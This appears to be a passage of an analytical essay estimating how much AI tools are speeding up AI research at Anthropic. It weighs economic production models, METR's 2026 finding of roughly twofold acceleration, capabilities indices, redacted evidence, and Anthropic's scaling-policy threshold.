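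The choice between the two formulas matters less when the uplift is small. With equal weights and an uplift of 2.83, a lab does its algorithm research 1.7 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and 1.6 times as fast under the formula with σ of 0.7. With an uplift of 100, the figures are 10 and about 4. It will therefore be hard to tell from present-day records which formula is right, even though forecasts of much faster progress depend on it.

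Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to estimate σ from company data, and it gave two opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how the balance of labor and compute changed along with wages and chip prices. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so labor could easily replace compute. When they counted experiments at the scale of the newest models, σ was −0.10, effectively zero, so labor could not replace compute. The estimates differ because each unit of computing has become cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-scale experiment has become more expensive as models have grown. Which estimate applies therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

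Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, which means that making researchers faster does not speed it up. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, so it is better read as a limiting case than as an estimate.

Spending also offers a way to estimate the exponent. If a lab spends efficiently, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. This would favor a lower exponent than Greenblatt's, though the cost includes the final training run as well as the experiments.

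Labs can also add chips. Kwa assumes that their compute triples each year, which, with an exponent of 0.45, would make research about 1.6 times as productive each year even if the researchers got no faster. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy more compute. The lab would then accelerate by more than the researcher uplift alone implies, and an outsider could easily attribute the whole acceleration to AI.

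### Working backward from faster progress

Cotra works backward from METR's then-new estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and asks how much faster the researchers would have to be to cause that.

If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the factor at roughly 2.5 to 3. A factor of 2.5 fits a lab that previously got two-thirds of its progress from algorithms (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), and a factor of 3 fits one that got half (1/2 × 3 + 1/2 = 2). Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

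The next step is to give researchers and experiment compute equal exponents of one half. If compute follows its usual path, the researcher uplift must equal the square of the algorithmic speed-up, so the uplift is 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people, and notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report gains of about twelvefold.

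The result is well above Kwa's, and the few months between the measurements can explain only part of the gap. In Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula, a tenfold uplift would require 100 times as much code if AI helped with nothing else. Even if code output had doubled again to 16 times its old level, other work would have to go about six times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations, in which agents handled the engineering but misjudged what their experiments showed. But those agents worked alone, while Anthropic's researchers have newer models and can correct their mistakes.

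The required uplift is smaller under other assumptions. If the exponent on labor is 0.7, doubling progress takes an uplift of only 3.7, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. More experiment compute also lowers the required uplift. With equal exponents, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes an uplift of 6.3 if compute stays on its old trend, but 3.1 if the lab has twice that much compute.

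AI may also have caused only part of the doubling. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. If the exponents are equal and two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, that acceleration requires an uplift of about 4.2.

Even an acceleration of 1.7 times surprised the people who build such models. In the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues, made less than three months earlier, its probability was below 4%. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In Greenblatt's formula, those figures correspond to researcher uplifts of about 1.4 to 2.0, in line with the lower estimates from code output. Either uplift had grown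 much larger than the forecasters thought, or the formulas convert uplift into progress inaccurately, or the measured acceleration is too high.

### When ideas get harder to find

The formulas so far describe the pace of research at one moment. Over time, each improvement usually takes more work than the last. A lab that finds the easy savings in training cost this year has to look harder next year, and if it works faster, it reaches the harder problems sooner.

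Cunningham and colleagues build on a standard economic model of this process, in which the growth of research effort determines how quickly a technology keeps improving. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. If that relationship holds, improving algorithms ninefold a year, which is twice the old rate on a logarithmic scale, requires research effort to grow ninefold a year too. Hiring and new chips supply the usual threefold growth, so AI has to supply another threefold increase every year. A one-time jump in uplift would speed up progress only temporarily.

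For progress to accelerate without extra people or chips, each better model has to raise research effort by enough to outpace the growing difficulty of further progress. Cunningham and colleagues find that this requires a gain in research effort of about 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of model ability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, the average gain was 9% per point, below the 15% required.

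Their estimate is generous because it uses the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff and counts it as a fourfold rise in total research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent, four times the labor yields only about 2.1 times the research effort, or 5% per point. But an average since early 2025 can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that it has risen.

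Another Forethought report estimates higher returns to research. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would let progress accelerate on its own once AI fully automates the work. The report measures effort by the number of human researchers, so if compute for experiments grew faster than staff, it understates the growth in effort and overstates the returns to research.

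### Assumptions and the data that would test them

The table shows how much each of the main assumptions matters. The last two rows use Greenblatt's formula for overall progress.

| Assumption | If it is wrong | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding took half of researchers' time before AI | With eight times the code, a share of one third gives an uplift of 2.0, and 60% gives 3.5 | Records of how researchers spent their time |
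| A merged line is worth as much as before | Halving its value cuts the uplift from 2.83 to 2.0 | Reviews of AI and human code that does the same job |
| AI helps only with code | If other work goes 1.3 times faster, the uplift is 3.2 | Timed trials of planning and analysis |
| Labor has an exponent of 0.55 | Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 3.7 at 0.7, and 21 at 0.3 | Research budgets, and projects with extra staff or chips |
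| Two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms | At one half, doubling overall progress takes 7.4 instead of 5.3 | Training compute of models released since 2024 |

Records of how researchers spend their time would also narrow down σ. In Kwa's model, researchers at a lab that now has eight times the code spend 17% of their time coding if σ is 0.5 and 83% if it is 2. Of the measures that Chan and colleagues proposed, capital's share of R&D spending is the most directly relevant to the exponents.

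The most convincing test of the exponents would randomly give some research teams more people and others more chips. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of the extra people. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers answered 1.3 times for researchers and 1.5 times for compute, the exponents would be about 0.38 and 0.58. The labor exponent would probably be too low for calculating the effect of uplift, because managers would be judging extra researchers rather than faster ones.

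## Measuring the pace of a whole lab

The economic models estimate a lab's pace from the speed of its staff. Evaluators can also score each model a lab builds and check whether the scores are rising faster than they used to. METR did this at Anthropic in the fall of 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This method needs a score that can compare a 2024 model with a 2026 one. No single benchmark provides such a score, because a test that was hard for the older model is usually too easy for the newer one.

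### One score from many benchmarks

A capabilities index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI's version, the ECI, uses a formula that also underlies modern intelligence tests:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI has only the scores, so it searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores at once.

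Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a middle model scores 88%. With *a* equal to 1, the middle model is 2 units ahead. It scores 27% on a harder benchmark, so its ability is 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty. A new model scores 73% on the harder benchmark, so its ability is 1 unit above that difficulty. The new model is therefore 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 units ahead of the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

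The scale's unit and zero point are conventions, as with temperature. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150, only because it changed the scale.

Anthropic's index, AECI, works the same way but includes some of the company's internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time, picks a date, and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it. Then

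acceleration = points gained per year after the date / points gained per year before it

METR put the break in October 2025. On its graph, which a forum user redrew in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the line after the break rises about 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 between the two slopes implies a rise of about 15 points a year before the break.

The choice of date can greatly change the result. In April 2026, Anthropic published two versions of this calculation in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28-fold. The 67.4-point rate covered only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it mostly reflected how good one model was.

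### A scale with no natural unit

A common objection to such an index is that nobody knows whether a point means the same thing at every level. On the formula's scale, with *a* equal to 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is about the same gain as going from 88% to 95%. This is due to the shape of the curve, which statisticians chose because it is convenient and usually fits. Other curves can fit about as well and would space the models differently.

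An uneven scale could make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose a lab's best model rises from 130 to 145 points in one year and from 145 to 174 in the next. The yearly gain has almost doubled, but if a point above 145 represents half as much ability as a point below it, the lab has improved at a nearly constant rate. Benchmark designers could also distort the scale because they aim new tests at whatever current models find hard, and a run of narrowly targeted tests can change how far apart successive models appear.

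The scale's arbitrary zero and unit don't matter here, because they cancel when one slope is divided by the other. Only uneven spacing matters, and comparing labs partly checks for it. If the scale were stretched above some level, every lab would seem to speed up on reaching that level. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Scores were much higher by then, so the scale would have to be stretched in two separate places to explain both changes.

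METR also measured how much the objection could matter by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1, which is almost none, to 2.9, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The index therefore supports some acceleration, but METR's confidence in a figure near two has to come partly from other evidence.

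### Eleven weeks of access

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

Anthropic shared figures on the main stages of training and the computing power each used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR also saw data on headcount and internal AI use. According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

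METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. In exchange, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the material because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged in a post on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

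### METR's estimates

| Analysis of the index | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second range is wider because it also accounts for the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale.

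METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the main analysis starts from too slow a baseline and 1.9 is an overestimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' scores would then be inflated relative to Anthropic's, and 1.4 would be a poor guide to Anthropic's own acceleration.

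Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. News coverage tended to leave out the limit to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The limit matters because METR's tests of public models found slower progress on tasks that need human judgment.

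METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes add together, AI alone would have sped it up 1.8-fold (1 + 0.8). If the causes multiply, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from the same report. METR called the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

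### What outsiders can check

The evidence for each conclusion is public to a different degree.

| METR's conclusion | Public evidence | Withheld evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | AECI scores, including those of unreleased models under labels such as "Model 3" | Other signs of acceleration |
| AI is now the main reason | Interview excerpts and staff polls | The main reasons for METR's judgment |
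| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration over the next year | The conclusion itself | METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The published interviews show how AI could be having this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously on parts of model training. The twelvefold gain that staff report comes from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

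Other excerpts suggest causes other than AI. dprkay counts 11 researchers quoted in the report, two of whom mentioned hiring as a leading cause. A third gave a "favored interpretation" that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the label "non-AI factor", so outsiders can't judge how good that explanation was.

Publishing everything might not settle the matter either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remain uncertain about how to put it together. Because of the redactions, the published evidence is strongest on whether Anthropic has sped up and weakest on the cause, which matters more for the rest of this subject.

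### More computing power

Some of the rise in any capabilities index comes from labs training each generation of models with more computing power. Steady growth in training compute is already part of the old trend, so only faster growth in compute could make the line steeper. METR saw Anthropic's figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

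Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If Anthropic has expanded this experiment compute in proportion to its researchers' gains, as Tadepalli expects, counting the expansion separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Labor has an exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, so if researchers' output and experiment compute rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives a rough estimate of 44%.

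Whether the extra chips count as a separate cause depends on the question. If Anthropic bought them only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, the whole acceleration would disappear without AI. If Anthropic would have had the chips anyway, or if a regulator is deciding whether to limit chips or AI use, it is worth separating the contributions of chips and AI. Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, so a published record of the company's experiment compute would be a good test of the argument.

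### A jump from larger models

Mythos Preview was the first of a new class of Anthropic models, reportedly larger than the Opus models. It scored 5.8 points above the old AECI trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, was only about 1 point above the trend, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview's jump therefore looked more like a one-time gain from a bigger model than the result of a faster research process.

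Scores for later models make a one-time jump a less likely explanation, since progress should then continue at the old rate from a higher starting point. Mowshowitz thinks one could defend that explanation with public models alone, but not with the unreleased ones, which continue along a steeper line. With those models included, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

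A jump and a lasting acceleration could both have happened. dprkay used Claude to fit METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and then a new slope, and got an acceleration of 1.63. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised it to 1.69. In another version, the Opus models alone were gaining 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models' 27 to 29. That can't last long, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may be training the Opus models partly on the Mythos models' outputs, which would let them catch up quickly even if Anthropic weren't discovering new methods any faster.

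These fits use few points, and some of the points may be different versions of the same model, as dprkay suspects from their matching dates. They are still a useful check, and most of the acceleration remains even with a generous allowance for a jump.

Unreleased models can also distort a trend. Suppose a lab's staff get each model two months before the public does, and two models are released a year apart. If an analyst dates the older model by its public release and the newer one by when staff got it, the gap shrinks to ten months and progress seems 20% faster. METR avoided this by dating models from the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, whether or not the company later released them.

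### Reasoning training, later than at OpenAI

The timing of the two labs' trend breaks suggests a different cause to nostalgebraist. OpenAI's break came around the introduction of reasoning models, which labs train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Agents in 2024 were too weak for anyone to credit them with the change. Anthropic's break was about the same size, and its trend was roughly linear before and after. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

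This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Their trend before October 2025 already includes OpenAI's acceleration, so it speeds up less afterward. But Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its trend changed, so the explanation holds only if the company expanded this kind of training later. It also doesn't explain the remaining 1.4.

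METR's own view is partly compatible with this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. In April, Anthropic similarly attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing the people responsible. It called this its most direct evidence but said it could not share the details.

METR and nostalgebraist disagree mainly about what happened next. If a new kind of training caused the acceleration, the pace should stay at its new level or fall as the easy gains run out, but it should keep rising if AI now does more of the research with each generation. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. That would favor AI as the cause, but the error bars are too wide to distinguish this pattern from a single straight line. A second acceleration at OpenAI, which has already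 had its gains from reasoning, would be stronger evidence that AI is the cause.

### Tuning to the tests

A lab can also raise its index by training models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. As with computing power, a constant amount of this training would not change the slope, but an increase in late 2025 would. This explanation overlaps with the previous one because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks.

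If that is what happened, the models did improve faster at checkable work, but the index overstates how much faster they became useful for other work. METR's conclusion would still hold, because it covers only well-specified tasks. But it would be weaker evidence that AI development sped up, because choosing experiments and interpreting their results are not well-specified tasks. The problem would be smaller if Anthropic tunes to benchmarks less than other labs, as METR suggests, but only if this stayed true after October 2025.

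No single rival explanation accounts for all the evidence, but a larger class of model, a late gain from reasoning training and more experiment compute could together account for a good part of it. A reader can reasonably accept that Anthropic's models have been improving faster and still be much less sure that AI caused four-fifths of the change.

### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's public account changed quickly in 2026. In April, it said AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace of progress. Its own index was already rising 1.86 times as fast as before on the more cautious calculation, so Anthropic was denying that AI had caused the speedup, not that its models were improving faster.

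In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which, as Brinsa describes it, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true of the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The 0.03 gap between the estimate and two is also tiny compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could have known whether the company's actual acceleration was above or below two.

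METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about the early warning threshold, which it thought those models might already have crossed. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had asked Anthropic to publish evidence that would show changes sooner. Anthropic had such indicators by August, but the most informative result was in the private version.

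After that, the public estimates rose. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. In early November, it said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

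### The threshold

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. As Cotra summarizes the July 2026 version, it has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

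Because of the words "or expects", the company could say in November that it had met the threshold without saying that its current models had doubled the pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's result doesn't exactly match the policy's definition, because its baseline is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025 rather than the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic had a faster stretch before then, a doubling of METR's baseline would not meet the definition. But AI was already giving researchers some help by 2025, which makes METR's baseline a little too fast and its ratio a little too low.

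Whether Anthropic had reached the policy's threshold in October also depends on how much of the acceleration AI must have caused. By METR's central estimates, AI alone sped up the pace by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8, so Anthropic would have fallen short if AI had to double the pace by itself. On Cotra's reading, the whole acceleration counts as long as AI is plausibly behind it, and METR's estimate of that is right at the threshold.

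Statements from the two other large labs cannot be compared with Anthropic's twofold figure. OpenAI's statement that it has an automated research intern concerns what its agents can do. Google DeepMind drew on RE-Bench when it judged in February that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its alert threshold. An agent's success at a research goal or a benchmark does not show how much faster the company's models are improving.
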